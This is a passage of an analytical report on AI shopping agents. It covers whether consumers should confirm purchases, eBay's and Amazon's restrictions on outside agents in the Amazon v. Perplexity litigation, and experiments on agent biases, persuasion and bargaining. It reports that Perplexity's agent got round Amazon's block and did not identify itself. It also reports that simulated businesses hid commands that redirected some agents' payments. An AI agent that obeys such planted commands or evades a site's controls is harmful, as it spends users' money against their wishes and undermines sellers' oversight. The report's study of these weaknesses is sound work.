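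This supports part of Meta's design. Muse users can switch off questions about routine tasks and keep them for purchases, where mistakes cost money. But both Muse and Wallet ask about a €3 carton of milk just as they do about a holiday. That does little harm while people rarely buy through agents. A household that did its weekly shopping through an agent would soon stop reading the questions unless it could approve a whole basket at once.

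Timing can also help. Asking for the budget before a search takes one short answer and can prevent several unsuitable proposals, as it would have for Heyneman. A person asked during a meeting is likely to say "yes" reflexively, but may consider the same question properly in the evening. Dots don't always get the timing right. Embiricos recalled that during early development, his dot warned him about a meeting three minutes before it began.

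The case for asking fewer questions depends on choosing the right ones, and the egg example shows the danger of letting the model alone choose them. Fixed code can check whether an order exceeds an amount, comes from a new seller or is non-refundable, but it can't easily determine whether Clara wants the hotel in June or July. The agent therefore has to show the date where she will see it on the approval screen, and that screen should be one of the few she gets that week.

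## Marketplaces that require a human buyer: eBay and Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent that checks with the consumer at the right moments still needs a marketplace that will accept its orders. In 2026 eBay told its customers not to use outside agents that place orders "without human review", and Amazon fought in court to keep Perplexity's agent out of its store. Both companies want a say in whether software may do the buying, whatever the buyer has chosen in the agent's settings.

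### eBay's clause

The wording first appeared in eBay's robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website automated visitors may use. Modern Retail reported this in December 2025 in *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website*. The user agreement has contained the wording since 20 February 2026, according to CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist*. Software can ignore robots.txt, but the agreement binds every customer with an account.

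Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents* prints eBay's old and new clauses together. The old clause already prohibited using robots, scrapers or "other automated means" to use the site without eBay's "prior express permission". The new clause adds buy-for-me agents, bots driven by large language models, and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review" as examples.

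That last phrase does little by itself, although it reads like a duty to seek confirmation. Suppose Clara's agent finds a used camera on eBay for €120, shows it to her and buys it after she says yes. She reviewed the order, but the agent still reached the site by automated means, so she has probably broken the agreement unless eBay approved the agent. She could argue that the phrase implies an exception for reviewed orders, but the examples are expressly not exhaustive. The clause also lets eBay approve an agent that never asks her anything.

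MediaPost's *eBay Blocks Third-Party Agentic Agents, Looks For New Attribution Models* names OpenAI's Operator as an agent with permission, since eBay was one of its launch partners. eBay's user agreement names no agents, but EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision* reports that eBay's robots.txt file singles out companies including Perplexity.

eBay's stated aim, as CX Network reports it, is to preserve the experience of human buyers and stop uncontrolled bots from harming that experience and eBay's revenue. Blaine Nielsen, an executive at Rithum, whose software connects retailers with marketplaces, makes a fuller case in E-Commerce Times' *AI Buying Agents Raise New Accountability Questions*. He expects some shoppers to demand late refunds on the ground that they never made the purchase themselves. That is a weak reason for a ban, because a marketplace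 can hold account holders responsible for their agents, as Nielsen himself expects.

His worry about auctions is more serious. An agent told to win a lamp might bid well past what the buyer would pay, and two such agents could keep raising the price against each other. But a buyer asked to confirm a bid in the last ten seconds of an auction will usually not have time to answer. A maximum bid set in advance protects the buyer better, and eBay has long offered automatic bidding up to such a maximum.

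### Amazon's complaint

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet, whose optional assistant can log in to a customer's store account and place orders. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Amazon asked Perplexity around late 2024 to stop using shopping agents in its store. Perplexity agreed, but started again with Comet.

Amazon blocked the assistant, but says Perplexity got round the block within 24 hours by updating its software. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive twice in September 2025, Perplexity made Comet free to the public on 2 October, and Amazon sent a formal demand to stop on 31 October and sued four days later.

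Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported that the complaint accused Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person. Programs usually identify themselves to websites with a short label called a user-agent string. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that Perplexity had declined to use one that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet.

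Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet out of customers' accounts during the lawsuit. She reasoned mainly that a customer's permission did not replace Amazon's, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), but she called it a close question. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put it on hold on 17 March, the day it was due to start (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

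### What the appeals court decided

On 4 August 2026 a three-judge panel vacated the injunction. Its reasoning is based on the path the data takes, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes. The browser on the customer's computer loads a page from Amazon. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the assistant to carry out in the browser. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

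The anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" as a person. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). On this reading, the customer accesses Amazon's computers with the tool's help. The court added that because the law is also a criminal statute, judges must resolve doubts in the defendant's favour, and that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution.

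The panel also weighed the harm to each side. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the panel found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and abstract. Amazon had argued, for example, that the assistant might not pick the best price or product. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

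This was a forecast of who would probably win, made on the evidence so far, and it covered only the two anti-hacking laws.

| Question | Position after the August ruling |
|---|---|
| Did Perplexity "access" Amazon's computers? | Probably not, on the record before the court |
| Is the customer's permission enough if Amazon objects? | Judge Chesney thought not. The appeals court did not need to decide |
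| Can Amazon ban agents in its terms of service? | The ruling does not prevent it |
| Is Perplexity liable in contract or tort? | Open |
| What if the provider's servers contact the shop directly, or the agent acts more independently? | Open, and riskier for the provider |

The last row means that two agents could seem identical to Clara, with her approving every order in both, yet only the one that works through her own browser clearly benefits from the ruling. Giving an agent more independence might also weaken its provider's defence that the user is the one acting. A provider that wants to stay close to the facts of this case therefore has a legal reason to keep asking for confirmation, even when the customer would rather not be asked.

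The ruling may also shift risk to the customer. If Clara is the one who enters the store, she is also the one who breaks its terms. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users. Amazon seems unlikely to sue a shopper over a vacuum cleaner, but it could easily close her account, and confirming every purchase would not make that less likely.

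### Since August

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The Software & Information Industry Association supported the request, arguing that the decision makes it unclear when the company operating an agent is responsible for what the agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The concern is fair, because if the assistant is only the customer's tool, a provider may also blame the customer when it buys the wrong thing. The panel had tried to limit that effect by leaving tort claims open. The court refused the rehearing on 10 September.

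Ten days later Amazon blocked Meta's agent, Muse, even though Muse asks its user to approve every purchase. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating terms they had accepted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's objections that Meta had not announced that Muse would use the store, that Muse does not identify itself, and that it appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods.

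On 21 September Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of misleading the appeals court. Constantin notes that Amazon's two moves rely more on contract law than on hacking law. Eslinger's *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (2026) reports that the judge indicated at a hearing on 20 November that a claim about Perplexity's own employees might be viable. Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that on 1 December she dismissed parts of the suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. No court has yet decided whether Perplexity must pay Amazon or stay off its site.

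### Security and advertising

Amazon has a reasonable case for knowing when software is using a customer's account, because it can't easily distinguish an agent that hides its identity from a thief with a stolen password. Customers may also be wrong to trust an agent. Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* reports that Comet users have sued Perplexity, alleging that the browser sends the company the full address of every page they visit, even after they switch off access to their browsing history. If that proves true, a shopper's approval of an agent is weak evidence for Amazon that her data is safe.

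But honest agents have little to gain from identifying themselves. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) examined Amazon's robots.txt on 22 September and found 101 groups of rules, 100 of which block a named visitor from the entire site, including Google's shopping agent. As long as sites block agents that identify themselves, providers will be tempted not to identify theirs. A duty to identify the agent would work better alongside a duty to admit well-behaved agents.

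Perplexity attributes the exclusion to advertising. It called the lawsuit a "bald attempt" to keep out agents that "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertisements, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. SiliconANGLE also suspected that advertising was the real issue, since tens of billions of dollars were at risk, and observed that Amazon's own shopping assistant keeps people looking at the site. Perplexity added in its appeal that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools, according to Atkins (2026) in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*.

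Perplexity competes with Amazon, so its account of Amazon's motives should be treated with some caution. EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, argues more broadly that large companies often use the anti-hacking law against newcomers whose tools could help users. Amazon's conduct gives these critics some support. Two months after the injunction, it added a new assistant, Alexa for Shopping, to its own search bar, and its Buy for Me feature shops on other companies' websites. etailment's *Amazon plant Produktdatenbank aus fremden Shopdaten* (2026) describes an internal draft for a product database that would use a crawler to collect data from other retailers' sites, though it is unclear whether Amazon will build it. Reading public product pages is less intrusive than logging in to a customer's account, but if Amazon collects other shops' prices while keeping outside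 agents away from its own, shoppers can compare prices easily only inside Amazon's store.

Amazon responds that a business may choose its partners. Its spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison works for a small restaurant, whose customers can eat elsewhere, but it is less persuasive for a marketplace that many sellers can't avoid. Shopping agents also differ from delivery apps, because a delivery app takes over part of the restaurant's service, while Clara's agent only places an order she could have placed herself.

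### "No barrier", except for ticket bots

The European Law Institute's model rules start from the opposite position. Under their "no barrier" principle, a trader should not put technical obstacles in the way of a consumer's agent, and contract terms that restrict agents should not bind the consumer. If a legislature adopted this approach, eBay could not enforce its clause against Clara, and Amazon would need a specific reason to turn Muse away.

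The principle has exceptions for legitimate interests, and the standard example is a bot that buys concert tickets to get around a limit per person. This exception concerns the software's effect on other buyers. If the limit is four tickets, an agent that buys four for Clara's family respects it, but a tout's program that buys 400 through 100 accounts does not. Human review would not reliably separate the two, since the tout would find it worthwhile to click "yes" 100 times.

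Goldman recalls that Ticketmaster won a US case in 2007 against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers grab scarce seats. He wonders whether, under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, Ticketmaster would now have claims only against the brokers. A rule against breaching the ticket limit would avoid this problem, because it could cover anyone who helps to evade the limit.

Scarcity is a problem even without touts. If agents buy all 1,000 tickets in two seconds, each staying within the purchase limit, people without agents get none. Requiring a human step would slow the agents down and give those people a chance, though it would somewhat disadvantage buyers who delegate. A lottery open for a day would also give people without agents a chance, and would be fairer because it would not reward whoever happens to be at a screen when sales open.

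The Commission left a merchant's duty to admit agents out of its Digital Fairness Act, although William Fry points out that this duty was the issue between Amazon and Perplexity. A European shopper could therefore choose full delegation under Article 26 and still find that the largest marketplaces refuse her agent.

### Where the buyer says yes

A required human step can help a buyer for the same reasons as any other confirmation, but whether it does depends largely on where she has to complete it. Suppose Clara's agent has found a vacuum cleaner for €165, and a marketplace requires her approval. With the earlier figures (a 2% chance of error, half of errors caught, €20 to send it back), checking saves her €0.20 on average, slightly less than the €0.25 her time is worth.

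If she may approve the order in the agent's app, that is all she loses. If she has to open the marketplace's page, she also sees sponsored offers. If one visit in five ends with her buying a model that costs €15 more and suits her no better, each visit costs her another €3 on average. The marketplace earns money from the advertisements, so it has a reason to require the visit even for purchases where the check is worthless to her.

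A marketplace that wanted to protect buyers could accept any approval it could verify, wherever the buyer gave it. Signed mandates like those in AP2 would provide the proof, and the marketplace could still ask buyers to confirm non-refundable or unusually large orders again. It would also apply the same rule to its own agent. Amazon's assistant can already buy at a preset price, so Amazon evidently doesn't think every order needs a human at the last step.

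Payment for access would be another warning sign. Nielsen lists "monetization" among the opportunities of letting in approved agents, along with identity checks and limits on traffic. A fee that covers the cost of verifying agents is defensible. But if a provider can pay to skip human review, the review was never meant to protect the buyer, and the provider will probably recover the fee from her or from the sellers it recommends.

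## Experiments with markets of AI buyers

A buyer who approves an order, whether in her agent's app or on the marketplace's page, sees only the offer her agent chose. She can catch a mistake in that offer, but not one that comes from the offers she never saw. *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, produced both kinds of mistake. In December 2025, AI agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees without asking anyone to approve a deal. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. In another case, an agent agreed to sell a broken folding bike for $38, although a stronger model got $65 for it from the same buyer in a parallel run.

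A confirmation screen would have stopped the snowboard purchase, because the man knew what he owned. But the prompt "Sell the bike for $38?" would probably have looked reasonable. People catch almost none of the errors like the bike sale when asked to confirm, however carefully they read, so asking them less often won't help them catch more.

### The top row

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop with eight products on a page. They shuffled the positions, varied prices, ratings and review counts, and attached labels at random, so the labels were unrelated to quality. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices.

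Claude chose one product 4.5% of the time when the product was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. With Claude or GPT-4.1 as the buyer, a seller whose product moved from the second row to the first could roughly double the price without losing sales. With Gemini, the seller could raise the price by only 17%. An "Overall Pick" label, the shop's own recommendation, raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8–9%.

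Suppose Clara's agent proposes a €24 box of coffee pods from the top row when an equally good box in the second row costs €16. The confirmation screen shows the right kind of pod and the correct price for the €24 box. She may notice that she is overpaying if she remembers what she paid last time, but she will have no earlier price to compare when she buys her first vacuum cleaner.

Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced their position bias. Also telling them to prioritise price made them much more sensitive to price and reduced the effect of the "Overall Pick" label, although some position bias remained. A household may therefore gain more from stating what it wants than from warning its agent about bias.

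These three models are now old. In a revised version of the paper, Allouah and colleagues report that agents have become better at simple tasks with one clearly best product, but still show strong position biases, even when they read a plain text list. They describe the same general pattern in a later poster, which features Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) reports more encouraging results from comparing 7,000 shopping sessions by five models with field data on human shoppers. The agents searched more widely than people did, and a low rank reduced a product's chance of being inspected by less than it did with human shoppers. Position affected the final choice mainly when the models ran at low reasoning effort, meaning they did little computation before answering. Part of the bias may therefore come from a setting that saves the provider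 money, and a confirmation screen wouldn't show that setting.

Allouah and colleagues also found that agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and ignored others, which matters more for competition than for any one buyer. A model update could drastically change which products they chose. Clara might then find an unfamiliar brand in her usual order, which she can see on the screen if she looks. A change of model would be a sensible trigger for a check-back.

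### Preferences nobody stated

An agent can also make consistent choices that its user would not have wanted. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 hotel-booking tasks based on 179 real New York hotels. Each task offered two or three hotels, and each model received it twice, with the hotels in a different order. Five models, all fairly small, picked the first hotel listed at least 88% of the time. The other 23 models' choices depended on the hotels themselves but reflected different preferences.

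On identical tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Even among the models that chose most consistently, average prices ranged from $247 to $346. One task offered a three-star hotel at $148 with a review score of 8.0 and a four-star hotel at $281 with a score of 8.2. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the three-star hotel, while Phi-4 Mini chose the four-star hotel.

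Neither choice is a clear error, as booking the wrong month would be. A traveller shown "four stars, $281" may well approve it, but might refuse if the screen also showed a three-star hotel with nearly the same score for $133 less.

Models from the same family also differed. At a reference rate of $250 a night, GPT-5.4 would pay $107 for one more point on the ten-point review scale, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the family, would pay $500. A provider that moved its customers to the smaller model to save on computing costs could raise their hotel bills without changing anything they see. The dollar amounts depended on how Kireyev presented the options, but the order of the models stayed the same.

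### What one sentence is worth

Sellers can take advantage of such preferences. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured how much more a seller could charge by doing so. They had agents choose between two models of headphones or two coffee machines with the same ratings and matching specifications, and added a sentence to one description, such as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." Then they raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time.

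The study covered 113,472 trials with seven models, most of them older ones such as GPT-4o. Six of the additions differed widely in strength, although each won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal. The price increase that cancelled their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from €2.40 to €32.10 on a €150 coffee machine.

Popularity can be informative, and Buecheler and colleagues don't claim that every agent swayed by it is irrational. But €32 is a lot to pay for that information when the ratings already match. Clara would approve a good coffee machine without learning that her agent had chosen it because of a sentence on the shop's page.

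A seller can sometimes increase sales to AI buyers by using AI to reword a product description. Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. Sales didn't measurably change in three quarters of cases, but they changed a lot in the rest. One phone cover's market share rose by 23.6 percentage points.

Checking back with the consumer doesn't necessarily undo the influence. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that people chose these books substantially more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when a traditional search page placed them prominently. The participants made the final choice themselves, so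 in effect they all confirmed their selections.

The harm may have been small. When participants could keep the book or take $1 instead, those the chatbot had persuaded were not significantly less likely to keep it. Many books are probably about equally good for a given reader. The same persuasion could cost much more if it led someone to buy a €600 washing machine when a €450 one would do.

### The first offer to arrive

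In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated whole markets in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. Each market had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses, and the businesses were restaurants or contractors. One customer wanted crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent had to search, send messages, compare proposals and pay.

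Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase as

U = V × F − P

where P is the price, V is what a satisfied request is worth to the customer (set at twice the average price), and F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 if it doesn't. If flautas cost $11 on average, V is $22. A suitable meal for $10 then brings a benefit of $12, and an equally suitable one for $13 brings $9. A $10 meal at a restaurant without live music brings a loss of $10. Missing the cheaper restaurant costs the customer $3, while choosing an unsuitable one costs her $22.

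That is a good argument for confirmation, since the most expensive mistakes are also the easiest to see. She would notice the wrong dish, and she would notice the missing live music if the screen listed her requirements. But she wouldn't learn about a cheaper restaurant that her agent never contacted.

When the agents received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. Increasing the number of results from three to a hundred cut the customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

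Bansal and colleagues suspect that one cause was the AI buyers' habit of accepting the first proposal. The buyers chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time, and in many cases they almost never chose the third. Under some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, which may overstate the harm. In a related test of search rankings, the three businesses were identical, and if the proposals were too, customers lost nothing when the buyer took the first. The losses with longer lists are better evidence that hasty choices hurt customers.

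Asking for confirmation could help here because the agent can keep collecting offers while it waits. If Clara takes ten minutes to answer, her agent can tell her if a better offer arrives in that time. Under full delegation, the provider would have to build in a waiting period.

Some businesses also tried to cheat by inventing awards and reviews, warning of food poisoning at competitors, or hiding commands for the agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two smaller open models did not, and hidden commands often redirected all their payments to the cheating business. If the screen showed the agent's reason, such as "featured in the Michelin Guide", a customer might doubt the claim and look it up, but showing the reason would rarely expose a hidden command.

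### Agents that haggle

Many shops don't negotiate prices with consumers, but software makes haggling easy enough that more of them could. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain with each other as buyers and sellers. They sampled 50 products from a set of electronics, vehicles and real estate, and gave the buyer one of five budgets. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost.

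Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while six of the nine models stayed below 3%. Some buyers paid more than the retail price, often after the seller had persuaded them to reveal a generous budget. Clara could catch either mistake on a screen that showed her limit and the retail price, but ordinary code could catch both without interrupting her.

Poor bargaining is harder to notice. When DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, acted as both buyer and seller, the buyer got an average discount of 6.1%. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the discount fell to 3.0%, and the average payment rose by about 2%. Sellers with a weak agent lost more, up to 14%. The average deal in this comparison was worth about $1.4 million, so the percentages mostly reflect real estate sales and may not hold for cheaper products such as headphones.

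If a household spends €4,000 a year, even a 2% overpayment would cost it €80, as much as if 2% of its purchases were worthless. Asking the consumer to confirm each purchase might catch half of the worthless ones, but it would catch none of the overpayment.

The buyer's spending limit can also raise the price. Discounts were nearly nine percentage points larger at the lowest budgets than at the highest, because agents with plenty of money tended to accept any price within their budget. Part of this gap is probably automatic, since a buyer who can't afford the retail price can buy only at a discount. The rest may be a reason to hide the limit from the model that bargains. A wallet could enforce Clara's €250 maximum while the agent bargains for the lowest price without knowing the maximum. The wallet would then sometimes reject a deal the agent negotiated, so the agent should make its offers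 subject to approval.

More recent studies suggest that larger models do not necessarily get better deals. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between size and performance. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of nine models bargaining in supply chains, results depended heavily on which company made the model. All nine also reached deals closer to an even split than theory predicts. A very patient buyer should have got 91% of the gains from the deal, but the models got 71% in that role. An impatient buyer should have got 13%, but they got 40%. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) similarly found that models conceded more when they were in a strong position and less when they were in a weak one.

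This could help a shopper who urgently needs a new fridge. But a shopper who can easily buy elsewhere may get a worse deal than her bargaining position justifies, and she is unlikely to suspect it because a price near the middle looks fair.

Opening offers also matter. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that final prices still followed the opening proposal closely with newer models. In the simulated trading of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the first offer influenced even the agents on the other side. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that it made little difference which side opened. These results are compatible if the size of the first number matters more than who names it. A shop could then gain by starting at €300 instead of €250. Clara would see "€240, reduced from €300", and the deal would look like a success.

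### Would people notice a weaker agent?

Project Deal tested this with real people and their own belongings. Claude interviewed each participant about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each agent had $100 to spend. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants didn't know that some agents might use Haiku, or which run would count. The run that counted, in which Opus represented everyone, produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

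For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are 12–13% of the mean price of $20.05. Opus users also completed about two more deals each.

In the survey afterwards, participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

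Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but the rankings are less clear evidence. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a moderate preference. People also ranked whole bundles of purchases and sales, and may reasonably have cared more about getting the right book than about saving $2.45.

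The result still suggests that confirmation screens would do little to help consumers recognise less fair deals. Participants saw their results from all four runs before answering, yet they didn't recognise the weaker agent's deals as less fair. An approval request with a single price and a "yes" button would give them far less information.

They also couldn't make up for a weaker agent by telling it to bargain aggressively. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. Buyers who asked for it didn't pay less. Giving an agent a clear goal may help more than telling it how to behave, as in the mock shop, where "prioritise price" worked better than "ignore position".

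### Making the missed offer visible

A provider could add information to the confirmation screen, but the right addition depends on the error.

| What went wrong | Would an ordinary confirmation screen reveal it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The agent buys a snowboard the person already owns | Yes | Showing the product clearly |
| The restaurant has no live music | Only if the screen mentions it | A list of the buyer's requirements, with any unmet ones marked |
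| The agent exceeds the budget | Yes, if she remembers her limit | A limit that the wallet enforces |
| The agent favours the top row or a "best-selling" claim | No | The cheapest comparable offer, shown next to the agent's choice |
| The agent takes the first offer | No | The number of offers compared, and a minimum waiting time |
| The agent bargains badly | No | Recent prices for the same item |

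Showing the consumer an alternative has a weakness, because the agent that made the first choice also has to find the alternative. If it never contacted a cheaper restaurant, it can't show that restaurant to the consumer. It may even offer a poor alternative that makes its first choice look good.

Outside tests can find problems with an agent's purchases that an individual buyer can't. An auditor could take a small random sample of the purchases, search much more thoroughly for the same products, and publish the average difference in price. Clara still wouldn't know whether she overpaid for her vacuum cleaner, but she would know if her agent pays, for example, 6% too much on average, and could switch to another. Kireyev and Buecheler and colleagues have published their test materials, so others can run the tests on new models. The tests would need to use the same model and reasoning effort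 that customers get.

### What simulated shops leave out

These experiments simplify real shopping and may make agents look worse than they would be in a well-built product. Agents that had to choose between two coffee machines could not reject both, look elsewhere or ask the user a question. The mock shop had one page of eight products, whereas a real agent may search several shops and know what its user bought last year. A commercial agent can also use ordinary code to sort offers by price before passing them to the model, which might remove much of the position effect.

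These experiments may also make agents look better than they would in real markets. The businesses in Bansal and colleagues' study didn't learn from one sale to the next, while real sellers could spend months finding out which words sway a popular agent. The simulated customers had precise wishes, so a computer could score how well the agents met them. Someone who wants "a nice restaurant" for her mother's birthday gives the agent more room to go wrong, and it's hard to measure how far its choice fell short of the best one. Project Deal used real goods and real people, but the people were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic deliberately kept the market friendly.

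Most of these studies also compare an agent with a perfect buyer or another agent, but Clara's practical alternative is to shop for herself. People also favour options at the top of the page, and few would contact a hundred restaurants to save $3 on dinner. Wadi and Ma's comparison with human shoppers covers how agents search, but not whether their users end up better off. A provider could test this by randomly offering some customers an agent that buys alone, others one that asks first, and the rest no agent, then comparing what the groups paid, returned and were still using six months later.

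## How much delegation a market order can bear

Even if such a trial found that households with agents pay less and return fewer goods, delegation could still harm the market, because the trial would measure only the effects on participating households. When a household switches coffee brands, its former roaster has a reason to improve and its new one has money to grow, and both affect what other people can buy next year. A market order is the coordination of supply and demand that comes from many buyers and sellers making such choices separately. An agent that serves millions of households makes many of those choices by the same method.

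### What a purchase does for other people

"The Use of Knowledge in Society", a 1945 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek, is the classic account of why separate choices matter. The knowledge an economy needs is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, and no planner could collect it all. Prices let people act on knowledge they don't have. If a source of tin dries up, the price rises and manufacturers use less tin, even if they never learn why.

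Shoppers have knowledge of this kind too. A household may find that one brand of coffee tastes bitter with the hard water in its town. It will probably never write to the roaster, but it can buy another brand, and if its neighbours do the same, the roaster sees its sales fall there. These choices also discipline sellers, since a roaster that quietly puts less coffee in each pod profits from it only if its customers stay. New products also depend on a few people choosing to buy them early.

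In economics, consumer sovereignty is the idea that buyers' choices direct what firms produce. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, includes a similar idea in its definition of consumer agency, which covers people's ability to influence markets as well as to understand their options and act on their preferences.

A household gets almost none of these wider benefits itself, so it has no reason to count them when it decides how often its agent should ask. The earlier rule for when asking pays leaves them out too. If e is the value to everyone else of the household making its own choice, the rule becomes

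p × L × d + e > c

In the earlier example of a €15 grocery item, asking saved the household €0.15 and cost it €0.25. Asking would still be worthwhile for society if e were above €0.10. e is probably close to zero for a toothpaste that hasn't changed in ten years, but it could be much more than the value of a minute's attention for a new roaster's first product.

### Autonomy as a condition of competition

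The German competition lawyer Rupprecht Podszun treats buyers' ability to decide as part of what competition law protects. In *Digital Ecosystems, Decision-Making, Competition, Consumers* (2019), the summary of a lecture, he argues that large platforms interfere with the decisions of consumers and other companies, and no longer act as neutral intermediaries that mainly save people time and trouble. He interprets the European cases against Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple as attempts to preserve people's capacity to decide, which he calls "digital autonomy" and considers a key element of markets.

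On this view, an agent can harm competition even when its user pays no more. Suppose Clara would have chosen brand D's coffee for €5, but her agent buys brand A's for the same price because the agent's provider favours A. Clara still gets decent coffee, but D has lost a sale despite making the coffee she wanted, so it has less reason to make good coffee in future.

Others reach similar conclusions from different parts of EU law. In *Consumer Autonomy and the Charter of Fundamental Rights*, Kirk finds a general principle of autonomy in the EU's economic rules that covers consumers as well as firms. In *Consumer Sovereignty and Competition Law*, Graef (2020) wants competition law to give more weight to freedom of choice when dominant firms use personal data to exploit individual weaknesses, because she thinks data protection and consumer law cannot fully remedy the harm.

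But delegating is also a choice. In *Algorithmic Consumers*, the most detailed legal analysis of software that buys for people, Gal and Elkin-Koren (2017) consider the argument that a consumer who picks her agent exercises autonomy "at a higher level". Competition would then move from products such as coffee to the agents that buy them, and a provider whose agent bought the wrong coffee would lose customers.

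Competition between agents works only if people can tell good agents from bad ones. Gal and Elkin-Koren warn that an agent may be a credence good, something whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it, like a car repair. In Anthropic's trading experiment, participants rated the weaker agent's deals just as fair as the stronger agent's. If most users can't tell the difference, competition between agents is a poor substitute for competition between brands.

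### A thousand households and four brands

In a town of 1,000 households, 400 prefer coffee brand A, 300 prefer B, 200 prefer C and 100 prefer D. Each household buys one pack a month, and all four brands cost €5. The table shows monthly sales under different assumptions about who chooses.

| Who chooses | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every household buys the brand it prefers | 400 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
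| All use agents that pick A | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 800 use such agents and 200 choose for themselves | 880 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
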